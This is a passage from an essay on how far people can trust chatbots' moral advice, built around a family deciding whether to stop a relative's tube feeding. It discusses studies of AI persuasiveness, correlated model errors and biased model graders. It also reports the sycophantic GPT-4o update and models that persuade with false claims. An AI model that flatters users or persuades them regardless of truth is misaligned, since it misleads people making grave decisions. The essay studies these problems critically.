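*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. In the first three, the persuaders tried to change people's attitudes to British policy questions in text conversations. The debaters could choose their topics and prepare in advance, and they practised for hours and competed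 for £1,000 bonuses, but the AI was more persuasive. The researchers then gave debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. The AI still beat them by about 4 percentage points. On average, a conversation with the AI moved attitudes about 14 points more than a control conversation.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the coached debaters took nearly two minutes to write 59 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per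 cent for the number of accurate claims.

Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but listeners had no way to know which kind they had.

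The fourth experiment was closer to a moral choice. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

Suppose a chatbot is right about cases like Helen's 60 per cent of the time. It tells her sister that the family may stop the feeding, she doubts it, and it argues until she is convinced. If it would convince her 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong, the probability that it is right is now

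(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

A more persuasive chatbot might convince her 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Being convinced would then raise the probability that it is right only from 0.60 to 0.61, while not being convinced would lower it to 0.43. If the two rates were equal, being convinced would leave the probability at 0.60. As chatbots become better at persuading, both rates approach 100 per cent, so being convinced becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

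Nobody can calculate these two rates from Hackenburg and colleagues' data, because policy questions have no agreed correct answers. People may also resist a false moral conclusion better than a false statistic. Few would accept, however long the argument, that the nurse may stop Helen's feeding for the sake of an inheritance. But a family has no such firm judgment to rely on when it faces the question that divides Adler and Brandt.

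Taking time might help. When the researchers contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Helen's family stopped the feeding, she would die within weeks, so they might act on a conviction they would no longer hold the following year.

The sister can depend less on a chatbot's reliability by judging for herself the considerations it raises, as she did with her friend's suggestion about the mother with cancer. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare this to looking out of the window when someone points at the rain, instead of taking his word for it. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the chatbot, because the person pointing can't control whether it rains, whereas a chatbot can select considerations that all favour one answer. She should ask it for the best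 case on each side, preferably in separate conversations, and before it has given its own view.

### When several models agree

The agreement of the two other chatbots with the first may give the sister little independent support. Models that learned from much the same text may be little better as independent sources than Goldman's guru and his followers, even if none of them copies another.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, of 349 models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent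 expected by chance. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer more than 99 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

A 2025 study found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More surprisingly, this was also true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the pattern has continued, today's leading models may be even more alike in their mistakes.

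These were questions of fact, and the measure doesn't carry over directly to a question with two answers, where two wrong models always coincide. For Helen's case, what matters is how often models are wrong about the same cases. Suppose each of two models is right 70 per cent of the time, and that when the first is wrong, the second is wrong too in 80 per cent of cases. To be right 70 per cent of the time overall, the second must then be right in about 91 per cent of the cases that the first gets right. If the family had thought the two answers equally likely, the first model's verdict multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, and the second model's agreement multiplies them by

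0.91 / 0.8 ≈ 1.14

The probability that the shared verdict is right rises from 0.70 to 0.73. If the models' mistakes were independent, it would rise to 0.84.

Asking more models may not help at all. The same figures would result if the models all repeated the most common view in their training text in about 71 per cent of cases and judged independently in the rest. If five models agreed, the probability that they were right would then be about 0.72, slightly lower than for two, because unanimity makes it more likely that they are all repeating the same view. With five fully independent models, the probability would be nearly 0.99.

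There is a little direct evidence that models agree on moral questions. In Hubbard and colleagues' experiment, four models from different developers nearly always made the same tragic choice, though the order of the options may have contributed. The biases that PsyPost describes also appeared in several models. If all three of the sister's chatbots favour inaction, they could agree about the tube for that reason alone. Neither result measures how often the models are wrong together, which we need to know for the calculation.

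Agreement between a chatbot and a person should be stronger evidence, since the person has learned about illness and death in other ways. But the sister would have to find out whether the hospital chaplain formed her own view or was repeating what a chatbot told her.

Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models and compared the grades with the correct answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The overrating was especially large for models from the grader's own company. Each grader also underrated models more accurate than itself. Researchers can measure and correct these errors on factual questions, but an issuer certifying a moral adviser could not, because it would have no answer key.

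### Who gains from agreeable advice

Goldman advises novices to ask what an expert stands to gain. A company that sells access to a chatbot gains when people keep using it, and people may prefer a chatbot that takes their side. Hubbard and colleagues warn that a tool may serve its maker's aim of increasing use while appearing only to help. Their example is a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model's answers so flattering that users complained and critics said it encouraged dangerous behavior. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. The episode shows that flattery can get into a product that many people use for advice, but not how often current models flatter people who ask moral questions. It also shows that companies have something to lose from flattery. But users complained because the flattery was obvious, and Helen's brother is unlikely to complain that a chatbot agreed with him about the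 tube for reasons that sounded sensible.

Suppose a model tells people what they hope to hear in 40 per cent of moral conversations and otherwise gives its own verdict, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Helen's brother hopes to stop the feeding, and the model tells him that he may. It would say this with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 if stopping is permissible, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it is not. If he had thought the two equally likely, he should now be about 59 per cent confident that stopping is permissible. If the model had told him to continue, he should have been 70 per cent confident that it was right, the same as if it never flattered anyone, because flattery would not have produced that answer.

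Companies that sell chatbots all have much the same interest in pleasing their users, so the brother can't avoid the problem by asking a competitor's model. He can ask again as if he hoped for the opposite answer, but if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, he may already have told it about his debts.
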